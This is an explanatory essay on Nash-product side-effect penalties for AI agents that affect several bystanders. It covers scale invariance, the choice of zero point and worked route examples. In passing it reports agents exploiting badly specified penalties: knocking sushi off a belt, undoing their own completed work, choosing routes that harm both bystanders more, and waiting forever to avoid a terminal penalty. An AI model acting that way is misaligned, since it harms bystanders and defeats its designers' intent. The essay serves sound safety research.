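# The Nash product as a penalty for AI side effects on several people: scale invariance and the choice of zero

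## Penalizing harm to several people at once

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward that lowers the reward when the agent's actions harm others. Designers need one because task rewards leave out some of what matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with an agent that is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent will walk into it. People can also be in the agent's way, often several of them with different things to lose.

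A penalty that covers several people has to combine measures of how well each person fares into one number. Most designs add or average these values, and some use only the lowest. The Nash product multiplies them. Changing the units of one person's value doesn't change how the product ranks outcomes, though it can change the ranking under the sum or the minimum. But the product's ranking depends on where each person's scale has its zero, and if one person's value is zero, the whole product is zero. No published side-effect penalty appears to use the Nash product, so the evidence on how one would behave comes mostly from welfare economics, the theory of fair division and AI work on related objectives.

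### States, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. The agent takes an action, the surroundings move to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The return from a state is the sum of all rewards from then on. These rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

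Other people have value functions too. A bystander is any person or agent, other than the AI, whose prospects the AI's actions can change. A bystander's value in a state is the future return they can expect from that state, measured on their own scale.

Harm is a loss relative to some state, called the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline as a separate design choice. At every step, their agent receives the task reward minus β times the current state's deviation from the baseline, where β sets the weight of the penalty. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline knocks the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it.

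The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Using it removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent that has earned its reward for lifting a vase off the belt puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only. It avoids both problems but needs a correction for delayed effects.

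Krakovna and colleagues propose a deviation measure called relative reachability. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each state has become for the agent to reach, counting any improvement as zero. The measure includes only the agent's own abilities.

### The considerate reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's prospects in that place. In their setting one agent learns, and the others follow fixed policies and act only after it has finished, like students who use a shared kitchen after a robot has cooked there. While the task is running, the robot's reward is

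α₁ · r₁

and on the step that takes it into a terminal state s′, one that it can never leave, its reward is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′).

Here r₁ is the ordinary task reward, and F combines the values of the others in the state the robot leaves behind. The paper calls the weights α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₂ = 0, the robot ignores everyone else. Strictly, F is a bonus that shrinks when others do worse, but a smaller bonus and a larger penalty have the same effect on what the robot chooses.

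Using the others' own values changes what the robot does. In one kitchen test, the next cook has an allergy that the robot does not share. A robot with no extra term leaves the kitchen contaminated. A robot that pictures itself as the next cook spends one step cleaning, but the next cook still cannot cook. The considerate robot, which uses the next cook's own values, spends two steps disinfecting, and the next cook loses nothing.

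The robot receives F only when it finishes, so it has a reason never to finish if it expects a bad F. Alamdari and colleagues prove that never finishing cannot be optimal if there is no discounting, every task reward is negative and some policy is certain to finish. Their proof covers the first form of F below.

The robot may not know what others want, so F works from a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). The 2022 paper gives three forms:

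- Expected future return: the sum of P(V) · V(s′) over all V.
- Worst-case future return: the lowest V(s′) among all V with positive probability.
- Penalized negative change: the sum of P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. The cap at V(s₀) means that the robot earns nothing for making anyone better off than at the start.

One experiment compares the three forms of F using the same room and agents. Six agents, each with its own entry point, have the goal of playing with a doll, and each step lowers an agent's return by 1. The first agent decides where to leave the doll for the rest. With the expected return, it leaves the doll near the majority. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the capped form, it leaves the doll where it found it, since any move would harm agent 6.

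In these formulas the set of value functions can stand for several people, several guesses about one person, or a mixture, so the "worst case" may be the person who fares worst or just a pessimistic guess. A second version of the reward averages over the guesses about each person to get one value per bystander, then adds these values, each weighted by a coefficient for that person. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same work, also includes a variant that replaces the outer sum with the minimum over people. The group's later restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), calls F an "aggregation function" and suggests two more options. One is the generalized Gini function, a weighted sum that gives larger weights to people with lower expected returns. The other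 is to choose a collective value function for each subgroup by voting.

The Nash product is not among these forms. The group knew of it, since *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) lists it with the sum and the minimum as a way to score how fairly a policy distributes goods over time, using the example of giving doughnuts to children. Follow-on work has continued to use averages. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages the negative changes across several value functions.

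Sums and averages depend on the scale of each agent's rewards, a known weakness that the 2022 paper's garden experiment illustrates. Three agents want to reach an exit and lose 1 point per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for agent 2, the learning agent walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 onto the longer path. The result depends jointly on the coefficient and the 20-point loss, and the setup provides no way to compare that loss with agent 3's extra steps. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that the coefficients could in principle correct for this but the right settings may be hard to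 find.

The difficulty is worse when the AI has to infer people's rewards from their behavior. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest sum, but it does not change that person's behavior, so the AI cannot detect the doubling. Nor can the AI detect a constant added to someone's rewards, so the paper considers existing methods based on Nash welfare flawed too. Rescaling one person's rewards does not change which policy has the highest product (the next section gives the proof), but adding a constant can, unless the zero shifts by the same amount.

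### The Nash product

Write v_i(s) for bystander i's value in state s, and z_i for that person's zero point, the level of value that counts as zero. For n bystanders, the Nash product is

N(s) = (v₁(s) − z₁) × (v₂(s) − z₂) × … × (vₙ(s) − zₙ).

The definition assumes that no factor is negative. Rewards of −1 per step, like those in the experiments above, can violate this assumption because they produce negative values. The zero point and the baseline are separate choices. The baseline is the value a person would have had without the harm, and the zero point is the minimum from which the product measures that person's value.

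The formula comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set two bargainers' utilities to zero at the outcome where they fail to cooperate. He showed that, under a few assumptions about rational, equally skilled bargainers, they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their utilities.

Two other expressions rank outcomes in the same order as the product. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the factors, which is easier to compute when there are many people. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product, which is on the same scale as a single person's value. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) explain in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* that any policy that maximizes the product also maximizes its root, because taking a root is strictly increasing on nonnegative numbers. The same argument applies to the logarithm when the products are positive.

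They study problems in which a single choice, such as the music in a shared workplace, serves many users with different tastes, and they describe earlier work that maximizes the Nash product in similar learning problems. The agents in that work share out benefits, whereas a penalty would use the same formula to limit what people lose.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a robot must finish its task by route A, B or C, which all serve the task equally well. The routes differ in how much value they leave two bystanders, Ana and Ben. If the robot did nothing, Ana and Ben would each have a baseline value of 10. Each person's zero point is 0 unless stated otherwise. Later sections reuse these numbers.

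| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 40 |
| Route B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 6 | 42 |
| Route C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

A robot that maximizes the sum takes route A, and one that maximizes the Nash product takes route B. Going from A to B lowers Ana's value from 10 to 7 and raises Ben's from 4 to 6. The sum falls by 1 because Ana loses more than Ben gains. The product depends on proportional changes, so it rises by 5 percent, since Ana's value is multiplied by 0.7, Ben's is multiplied by 1.5, and 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. On route C Ben's value is 0, so the product would be 0 even if Ana's value were a million.

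Some published forms of F also lead to A, and others to B. The expected return, with equal probability on Ana's and Ben's value functions, is half the sum and leads to A. Capping the values at their initial-state levels changes nothing if those are also 10, because nobody's value rises above 10. The minimum leads to B. So does a Gini function with weight 2 on the worse-off person and weight 1 on the other, which gives 18 for A and 19 for B. A designer who only wants the robot to spare Ben can therefore use the minimum or this Gini function instead of a product.

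The product and the minimum lead to different choices if Ana's value on route B is 6 instead of 7. The lowest value on B is still 6, so a robot using the minimum still chooses B over A. The product on B falls to 36, below the 40 on A, so a robot using the product switches to A. Ana's losses lower the product from the start, but they don't affect the minimum until she becomes the worst-off person.

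The choice between the product and its logarithm matters when the task reward differs between routes. If B in the table gives the robot 1 unit less task reward than A, with both caring coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the robot takes B under the plain product, because B's lead of 2 outweighs the lost reward. With natural logarithms, A scores 3.69 and B scores 3.74, a lead of only 0.05, so the robot takes A. A designer who switches between the two forms has to set α₂ again.

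## What changing one person's units leaves unchanged

Ana's and Ben's values run from 0 to 10 only because someone chose those units. Suppose a designer records Ben's values in units a tenth the size, so that all his numbers, including his zero point, grow by a factor of c = 10. Ben's factor in the Nash product becomes

c · v − c · z = c · (v − z),

and the product in every state becomes c times its old size. Multiplying a whole list of numbers by the same positive constant keeps them in the same order, so one state has a higher product than another after the change exactly when it did before.

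In Ben's new units, the robot's options look like this:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 400 |
| Route B | 7 | 60 | 67 | 7 | 420 |
| Route C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | 10 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 1,000 |

The sum now leads to route B instead of A, because Ben's gain from switching to B counts as 20 instead of 2, while Ana's loss is still 3. The minimum now leads to A instead of B, because Ana now has the lowest number on both routes. The product still leads to B, by the same 5 percent.

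### Why only ratios count

Ben's value on B is 1.5 times his value on A in either unit. The difference between the two values is 2 in one unit and 20 in the other, so we can't learn anything about Ben from its size. Comparisons of level between people also depend on the unit. On route A, Ben has less than Ana in the first table and four times as much in the second. It is therefore misleading to describe the product as a rule that favors the worse-off person, because the product compares only proportional changes.

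A common response to mismatched units is to normalize, dividing each person's values by some standard amount before adding them. But which route has the highest sum can depend on the standard the designer picks. If the designer divides by each person's baseline of 10, the sums are 1.4 for A and 1.3 for B, so A wins. If the designer divides by each person's total over the three routes (27 for Ana, 10 for Ben), the sums are 0.77 and 0.86, so B wins. The product is highest for B under both standards.

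Results from voting theory show how much this matters. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) study voting rules that choose a lottery over m alternatives using only each voter's ranking of them. They evaluate a rule by the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. If welfare is the sum of utilities and voters can use any scale, no rule can guarantee a ratio better than the order of m. Requiring each voter's utilities to add up to 1 lowers the best guarantee to the order of √m. For Nash welfare, the best guarantee is of the order of log m with or without this requirement, because any rescaling of a voter's utilities cancels out of the ratio.

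Invariance also removes one reason to misreport. *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin's textbook chapter on ranking distributions of welfare, describes people who share a room and a radio with five stations. Each person likes exactly one station, some more intensely than others. A manager who maximizes the Nash product gives each station a share of the time equal to the share of people who like it. The intensities don't affect the schedule chosen, because they add the same constant to the logarithm of the product under every schedule. A manager who maximizes the sum of utilities may play only the station of a few very vocal fans, so people can gain by exaggerating their enjoyment. If the manager maximizes the lowest utility, they can gain by understating it. Neither tactic works under the Nash product, though people can still gain by overstating their zero point.

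### From invariance back to the product

The reasoning also works in reverse. Suppose a designer wants a consistent ranking of outcomes in which everyone's value, measured from their zero point, is positive. The designer asks for three properties:

- Symmetry: swapping two people's numbers makes an outcome neither better nor worse.
- Monotonicity: raising one person's value while lowering nobody's makes an outcome better.
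- Invariance: multiplying one person's values by a positive constant, in all outcomes at once, leaves the ranking as it was.

Only the ranking given by the Nash product has all three. Two people are enough to show why.

1. Take two outcomes with the same product, such as (10, 4) and (8, 5). Divide Ana's values by 8 and Ben's by 5. By invariance, the question is now how (1.25, 0.8) compares with (1, 1).
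2. Suppose (1.25, 0.8) is better than (1, 1). By symmetry, (0.8, 1.25) is also better than (1, 1).
3. In that second comparison, multiply Ana's values by 1.25 and Ben's by 0.8. Then (0.8, 1.25) turns into (1, 1), and (1, 1) turns into (1.25, 0.8). So (1, 1) is better than (1.25, 0.8), which contradicts step 2. Supposing that (1.25, 0.8) is worse leads to the same contradiction, so the two outcomes tie.
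4. Now compare route B, (7, 6), with route A, (10, 4). The outcome (7, 5.71) has a product of 40, so it ties with A. Route B gives Ana the same and Ben more, so by monotonicity B is better than A.

For n people, the swap in step 2 becomes a rotation that moves each person's number to the next person. If the numbers in an outcome multiply to 1, multiplying all n of its rotations person by person gives everyone 1, and the contradiction follows in the same way.

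Without the symmetry assumption, the designer can raise each factor to its own power. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove that these weighted products are the only continuous rankings of positive values that satisfy invariance and the strong Pareto principle, which ranks an outcome higher if someone gains and nobody loses. With a power of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, route A scores 400 and route B scores 294, so the robot takes A.

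The considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues gives each bystander a caring coefficient. If a designer adapts that reward into a product, multiplying a bystander's term by the coefficient has the same effect as changing that person's units, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. To make Ana count for more, the designer has to use her coefficient as an exponent.

The values must also be positive. Weymark and Tsui show that if values can have either sign, the only continuous rankings left are dictatorships, in which one person's value settles every comparison. Their result needs only a weaker Pareto principle, that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a shorter proof, and its central step is easy to follow with two people.

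Rescaling either person's units leaves (0, 0) unchanged. Positive rescaling can turn any outcome that is positive for Ana and negative for Ben into any other such outcome, so all of them must rank on the same side of (0, 0). Suppose they all rank below it, and so do all outcomes that are negative for Ana and positive for Ben. Then (0, −1) also ranks below (0, 0), because some outcome that ranks below (0, 0) is better for both people than (0, −1). By continuity, some (−δ, 0) close to (0, 0), with δ > 0, ranks above (0, −1). By the same reasoning, some (0, −ε), with ε > 0, ranks above (−δ, 0). But multiplying Ben's values by ε in the comparison between (−δ, 0) and (0, −1) puts (−δ, 0) above (0, −ε), which is a contradiction. So for one of the two people, any gain above zero must outweigh any loss to the other. Nebel then extends that person's power to every comparison.

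A designer therefore has to choose zero points that keep everyone's value positive before the argument for the product even starts.

### Nash's axioms

Nash derived the product differently, from assumptions about bargaining. He starts from each person's preferences among lotteries. These fix a utility function except for its unit and its zero, so that a · u + b describes the same preferences as u for any positive a. Setting the utility of no agreement to zero removes b and leaves a free. Nash then makes three assumptions about the bargain:

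- The bargainers do not settle on one outcome if another available outcome gives both of them more.
- If they would choose some bargain from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- If the set of available utilities is symmetric between them, they end up with equal utilities.

Nash made scale invariance part of his definition of utility, so it is not on this list. Later accounts usually state it as a fourth condition. The proof depends on it because Nash rescales both people's utilities so that the available outcome with the highest product sits at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such an outcome and (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The set of available outcomes therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the bargainers and has one side along the line where utilities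 add up to 2. By the first and third assumptions, the bargainers would choose (1, 1) from that square. The set of available outcomes is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by the second assumption they choose (1, 1) from it as well.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Maximizing the sum gives the same trade, except that Bill keeps the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack at 1.

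Multiplying Jack's utilities by 10 doesn't change the best trade under the product. Under the sum, Jack should now get every object except perhaps the pen, which has a utility of 10 for each man. Bill would end up worse off than if he had never traded, even though neither man's preferences have changed.

The argument does not transfer directly to a penalty. Nash's bargainers choose one outcome from a set that includes every lottery over its members, and both stand to gain. A penalty has to rank all the outcomes the robot can cause, most of which leave someone worse off. The four-step proof above suits a penalty better because it requires neither lotteries nor anyone's agreement.

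### What a shared change of units allows

Invariance to rescaling one person's values is a much stronger requirement than invariance to rescaling everyone's values together. Moulin shows the difference by adding requirements one at a time. The first is that the comparison between two outcomes should not depend on people whose value is the same in both. Together with continuity, this means that outcomes are ranked by a sum of the form g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … + g(vₙ) for some increasing function g.

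Next Moulin requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's values are multiplied by the same positive constant. For positive values, that leaves three kinds of function:

- g(v) = v^p, with p positive
- g(v) = log v
- g(v) = −v^(−q), with q positive

Powers qualify because a common factor λ comes out of every term as λ^p. The sum is the case p = 1, and the logarithm, which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does, is the limit as p or q approaches zero. Moulin's last requirement is that moving value from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total or widening the gap, must not make things worse, which rules out powers above 1. As q grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin, which compares the lowest values first, then the second lowest, and so on.

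All of these rules give the same answer whether a designer measures everyone in minutes or in hours. Changing Ben's units alone is another matter:

| Rule | A and B, original units | Choice | A and B, Ben × 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 116, 85 | A | 1,700, 3,649 | B |
| Sum | 14, 13 | A | 50, 67 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 5.16, 5.10 | A | 9.49, 10.39 | B |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.69, 3.74 | B | 5.99, 6.04 | B |
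| Minus the sum of reciprocals | −0.350, −0.310 | B | −0.125, −0.160 | A |
| Lowest value | 4, 6 | B | 10, 7 | A |

Ben does better on route B. Enlarging his numbers gets him B under the rules above the logarithm in the table, and loses him B under the rules below it. Moulin gives the general version as an exercise, in which inflating one's scale helps for every positive p and shrinking it helps for every positive q. Under the logarithm, which lies between these cases, neither has any effect.

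Moulin notes that the sum is the only rule whose ranking stays the same when a different constant is added to each person's values. Leximin's ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation, even a nonlinear one, provided that it is the same for everyone. The sum therefore suits a designer who knows everyone's units but not their zeros, while the product suits one who knows only the zeros, though an AI that infers rewards from behavior may know neither the units nor the zeros.

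Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) rely on the same result in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, a game theory paper on the "price of anarchy", which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare that self-interested players reach in equilibrium. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs changes nobody's behavior, but it raises this ratio from 1.5 to 1.625 if welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. If welfare is the product, the ratio stays at 2.25. They measure each player's payoff as a surplus over a fallback outcome and assume that every surplus is positive, so they too need a zero point before they can use the invariance.

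### Reward scales in a learning agent

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from scale invariance that the relative scales of different users' rewards "do not need to be tuned". Their agent keeps a running total of each user's rewards. At every step, it adds each user's total to its forecast of that user's future rewards, and takes the action whose sums give the highest Nash welfare.

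One test of the claim uses a grid world where an agent collects gold, gems and swords, and each resource stands for a user. When all three are worth the same, the Nash agent collects a balanced mix, while an agent that maximizes a weighted sum tends to neglect swords. A designer might try to correct this by raising the value of a sword to 50. The weighted-sum agent then collects swords and ignores gems, while the Nash agent collects roughly the same mix as before.

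A weighted sum can fail even when the weights are chosen carefully. In a second test, a taxi agent has several pairs of pickup and drop-off points to serve, and each pair counts as a user. Fan and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best Nash welfare, but no combination they tried led the taxi to serve every pair.

The experiments support the claim for agents whose whole objective is the Nash product, but the invariance is only approximate because Fan and colleagues add a small positive constant inside each logarithm to keep it defined at zero. They also consider only policies under which nobody's total is negative. A more basic difference is that a robot with a side-effect penalty also has a task reward, which is not part of the product.

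### Adding the product to a task reward

Suppose route A earns the robot 5 more task reward than route B. Both caring coefficients are 1, and there is no discounting. Taking B's task reward as 0, the totals are:

| Form of F | Ben's units | Route A | Route B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | original | 45 | 42 | A, by 3 |
| Nash product | × 10 | 405 | 420 | B, by 15 |
| Logarithm | original | 8.69 | 3.74 | A, by 4.95 |
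| Logarithm | × 10 | 10.99 | 6.04 | A, by 4.95 |

With the plain product, changing Ben's units changes what the robot does. Rescaling Ben's units by a factor of 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes by F the same, but B's lead in F grows from 2 to 20, while the units of the task reward it is weighed against stay fixed. The effect is the same as multiplying α₂ by 10. Taking the n-th root only reduces the problem, because with two bystanders the lead still grows by a factor of √10.

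The plain product has a related defect when bystanders join or leave. Suppose a third person has a value of 10 on every route, so the robot's choice makes no difference to them. The products become 400 and 420, and the robot switches from A to B, just as it did when Ben's units changed. Moulin's first requirement is that unaffected people have no influence. Ranking routes by the product alone meets this requirement, but adding the product to something else violates it.

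With the logarithm, B's lead in F is ln(42/40), or about 0.049, in any units and with any number of unaffected bystanders. This makes the weight easier to interpret. With α₂ = 100, a 1 percent loss in any one person's value offsets about 1 unit of task reward, and halving someone's value offsets about 69. With α₂ = 1, the robot would lower Ben's value from 6 to 4 for a small bonus. It gives up the 5 extra units on route A only if α₂ is above about 102. Choosing α₂ still requires a judgment about how much harm the task justifies, which can't be derived from any invariance property.

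The product and its logarithm also rank guaranteed outcomes the same way but can rank risky ones differently. Suppose one route leaves Ana and Ben at (10, 10) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and another leaves them at (5, 5) for sure. The risky route has the higher average product (50.5 versus 25), but the safe route has the higher average logarithm (3.22 versus 2.30). Changing either person's units doesn't affect either ranking.

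The order in which the robot averages and multiplies also matters. Fan and colleagues compare a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a sure outcome of slightly less than 0.5 for each person. Averaging each person's value first puts the coin toss ahead, though one person always ends up with 0. Multiplying first gives the coin toss a score of 0. The considerate reward multiplies first, because the robot receives F for the terminal state it reaches. But each person's value in that state is already an average over what may happen to them later.

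### The constant that the logarithm leaves behind

Multiplying Ben's utility by 10 adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the logarithm of the Nash product in every terminal state. If the robot is certain to finish and there is no discounting, it receives the extra 2.30 whatever it does, so its choice stays the same. If it might not finish, or if there is discounting, the added constant can change its choice.

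With discounting, changing one person's units can change which route the robot takes. Let γ be 0.99, let route B take one step longer than route A, and let both earn the same discounted task reward. Discounted to the moment when route A would end, F is worth 3.689 on A and 0.99 × 3.738 = 3.700 on B, so the robot takes B. If Ben's values are multiplied by ten, the figures become 5.991 and 5.980, and the robot takes A. Every route now ends in a larger bonus, so arriving a step sooner is worth enough to outweigh B's small lead.

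Changing one person's units can also change whether the robot finishes at all. Suppose its task reward is 0 while it waits and 0.5 when it finishes, without discounting. In the original units, finishing by route B brings 0.5 plus the logarithm of the product, 3.74, so the robot finishes. If the designer measures Ben in units 100 times larger, the product on B falls to 0.42 and its logarithm to −0.87. Finishing by B now brings −0.37, and by A slightly less, so the robot does better to wait forever, which brings 0. Alamdari and colleagues' guarantee that the robot will finish does not apply here, because it requires every task reward to be negative.

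The constant disappears if the designer divides each person's value by its baseline before taking the logarithm, because Ben's units then cancel within his term. The kept-share form in the next section does this.

A designer can test whether the finished system depends on one bystander's units by multiplying that person's value function and zero point by 10, leaving everything else alone, solving or training again, and seeing whether the policy changes. The designer should also try a factor of 0.01, since the robot above stopped finishing only when Ben's numbers shrank, and repeat both tests for each bystander. The test has to include the task reward, the discount factor and any constants inside the logarithm, because the product alone always passes. A trained agent's policy can differ between runs by chance, so the designer needs several runs in the original units for comparison.

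## Multiplying losses, gains or what people keep

In Nash's barter, Bill and Jack both end up better off than they started, so he could multiply their gains. A designer who copies the formula into a side-effect penalty could measure each bystander's gain from the inaction baseline in the same way. But a robot in people's way mostly causes losses, which are negative gains. Suppose the robot also has a route D, which leaves Ana and Ben with values of 4 and 2. Measured from the baseline of (10, 10), the products are:

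| Outcome | Ana's change | Ben's change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route A | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Route B | −3 | −4 | 12 |
| Route C | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Route D | −6 | −8 | 48 |

Route D is worse than route B for both people, but it scores four times as high, because doubling two losses quadruples their product. A robot that maximizes this score would take route D even if it could avoid harming anyone.

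The robot's preference also depends on how many people are harmed. If a third bystander loses 1 on routes B and D, the scores become −12 and −48, and the robot prefers B to D. If a fourth person also loses 1 on both routes, the robot prefers D again. The logarithmic form fails more visibly, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

Raw values can have the same problem. In the doll experiment of Alamdari and colleagues, an agent 3 steps from its goal has a value of −3. If the robot leaves the doll 3 steps from one agent and 4 from another, their values are −3 and −4, and the product is 12. If it leaves the doll 6 and 8 steps away, the product is 48, so a robot that maximizes the product makes both agents walk twice as far.

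A designer can make the factors positive by adding a constant c to every change. Route A then scores c × (c − 6), and route B scores (c − 3) × (c − 4). With c = 10, the scores are 40 and 42, as in the original example, so route B wins. With c = 100, they are 9,400 and 9,312, so route A wins, as it does under the sum. The routes tie at c = 12. For losses x and y, the score is c² − c(x + y) + xy, so when c is large, the route with the smaller total loss almost always wins. Adding c puts the zero point c units below the baseline, and the designer needs a reason for putting it there.

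A related problem arises when people divide tasks. Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024) point out in *Matching Markets with Chores* that if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, adding 100 to each makes any division look almost perfectly fair, because nobody then values another person's share at more than 1.01 times their own.

### Gains and losses in the same outcome

Nebel's proof rules out every continuous ranking of positive and negative changes except a dictatorship. Giving up continuity at zero doesn't help much, though a designer might accept a jump there on the grounds that turning a gain into a loss is a special kind of change.

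Suppose a ranking doesn't depend on the units used for each person, and ranks an outcome higher whenever someone does better and nobody does worse. Compare (1, −1), where Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 1, with (−1, 1). These two outcomes can't tie. If they did, doubling Ana's numbers would make (2, −1) tie with (−2, 1). But (2, −1) is better than (1, −1), and (−2, 1) is worse than (−1, 1), so (2, −1) must rank above (−2, 1).

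So either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) ranks higher. Suppose (1, −1) does. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 0.01 and Ben's by a million doesn't change the ranking, so (0.01, −1,000,000) ranks above (−0.01, 1,000,000). With suitable multipliers, the same argument puts every outcome in which Ana gains and Ben loses above every outcome in which Ben gains and Ana loses. The ranking therefore has to favor either Ana or Ben, however much each gains or loses.

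Other combinations of signs behave similarly. The ranking first sorts outcomes by who is above zero and who is below, and it uses the amounts only to compare outcomes with the same pattern of signs. If the ranking is continuous within each pattern, it multiplies the gains there and divides by the losses, each raised to some power. When everyone loses and the powers are equal, the best outcome has the smallest product of losses.

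### Minimizing the product of losses

Under this rule, route B still scores 12 and route D 48, but lower is now better, so the robot prefers B to D. Routes A and C score 0, as does inaction. Ana loses nothing in any of these cases, so Ben's losses don't affect the score, and the robot is indifferent between inaction and leaving him with nothing. It prefers even route C to route B, where both people lose something.

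The rule also concentrates harm when nobody's loss is zero. Suppose the robot has to cause a total loss of 8:

| Ana's loss, Ben's loss | Product of losses | What they have left | Product of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 16 | 6, 6 | 36 |
| 1, 7 | 7 | 9, 3 | 27 |
| 0, 8 | 0 | 10, 2 | 20 |

A robot that minimizes the product of people's losses puts the whole burden on one person, while a robot that maximizes the product of what people keep splits the burden evenly.

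No formula that measures losses from the baseline can fix this. Suppose the robot must choose between an outcome where Ana loses 1 and Ben loses nothing, and one where Ben loses 1 and Ana loses nothing. If the rule treats them alike, the outcomes tie. A scale-invariant rule ranks outcomes the same way after we double Ana's numbers, so Ana losing 2 also ties with Ben losing 1, and therefore with Ana losing 1. The rule must violate scale invariance, equal treatment, or the principle that a bigger loss to one person is worse when nothing else changes. The product of losses violates that last principle.

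There is still an argument for the rule, based on what a designer can find out. Suppose a designer knows each person's worst alternative and wants the ranking of existing options, including lotteries over them, to stay the same when a new option appears, provided that nobody finds the new option worse than their current worst. The comparison between two lotteries can then depend only on each person's utilities measured from their worst alternative. The units of those utilities are arbitrary, so the ranking is scale invariant. If the ranking also treats people alike and places an option higher when everyone prefers it, it must be the Nash product with each person's zero at their worst alternative, by much the same reasoning as the four-step proof above.

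For a robot, the worst alternative may be hard to identify, while the best one for bystanders is often inaction. A designer could instead require that adding an option leave the ranking of the others unchanged if nobody prefers it to their current best. Reversing everyone's preferences turns this into the previous problem, because each person's best alternative becomes their worst. Reversing the resulting ranking gives a rule that sets each person's zero at their best alternative and multiplies the distances below it, with smaller products ranked better. If inaction is best for everyone, this is the product of their losses relative to inaction.

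The choice between these rules affects how the robot ranks a coin toss between two options. Suppose Ana loses 1 and Ben loses 4 under one option, and the losses are reversed under the other. Both options have a product of losses of 4. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected loss of 2.5, for a product of 6.25, so it ranks below both. If the zero is instead 10 units below the best alternative, the options leave Ana and Ben with (9, 6) and (6, 9), and both products are 54. The coin toss leaves each with an expected 7.5, for a product of 56.25, so it ranks above both. Under the product of losses, the robot would therefore choose who bears the larger loss rather than give both people the same chance of bearing it.

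### Evidence from dividing chores

Researchers in fair division have tried these formulas on chores. They usually judge a division by whether it causes envy, which means someone would prefer another person's share. But bystanders usually can't swap harms, and a robot can often reduce the total harm, whereas all the chores must be done. The chore examples are therefore better evidence of how the formulas treat losses than of what a penalty should achieve.

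Garg and colleagues divide two chores between two people, each of whom must do one unit of work in total. They can split the chores, and the fractions can also stand for probabilities. The easier chore costs the first person 1 and the second person nothing. The harder one costs the first person C and the second person 1. If the first person does a fraction t of the harder chore, the product of their costs is

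(C · t + 1 − t) × (1 − t).

The product of their costs reaches its minimum of 0 at t = 1, where the first person does all of the harder chore at a cost of C and the second person's cost is 0. This is true however large C is, even though each would have had a cost of 1 if they had swapped.

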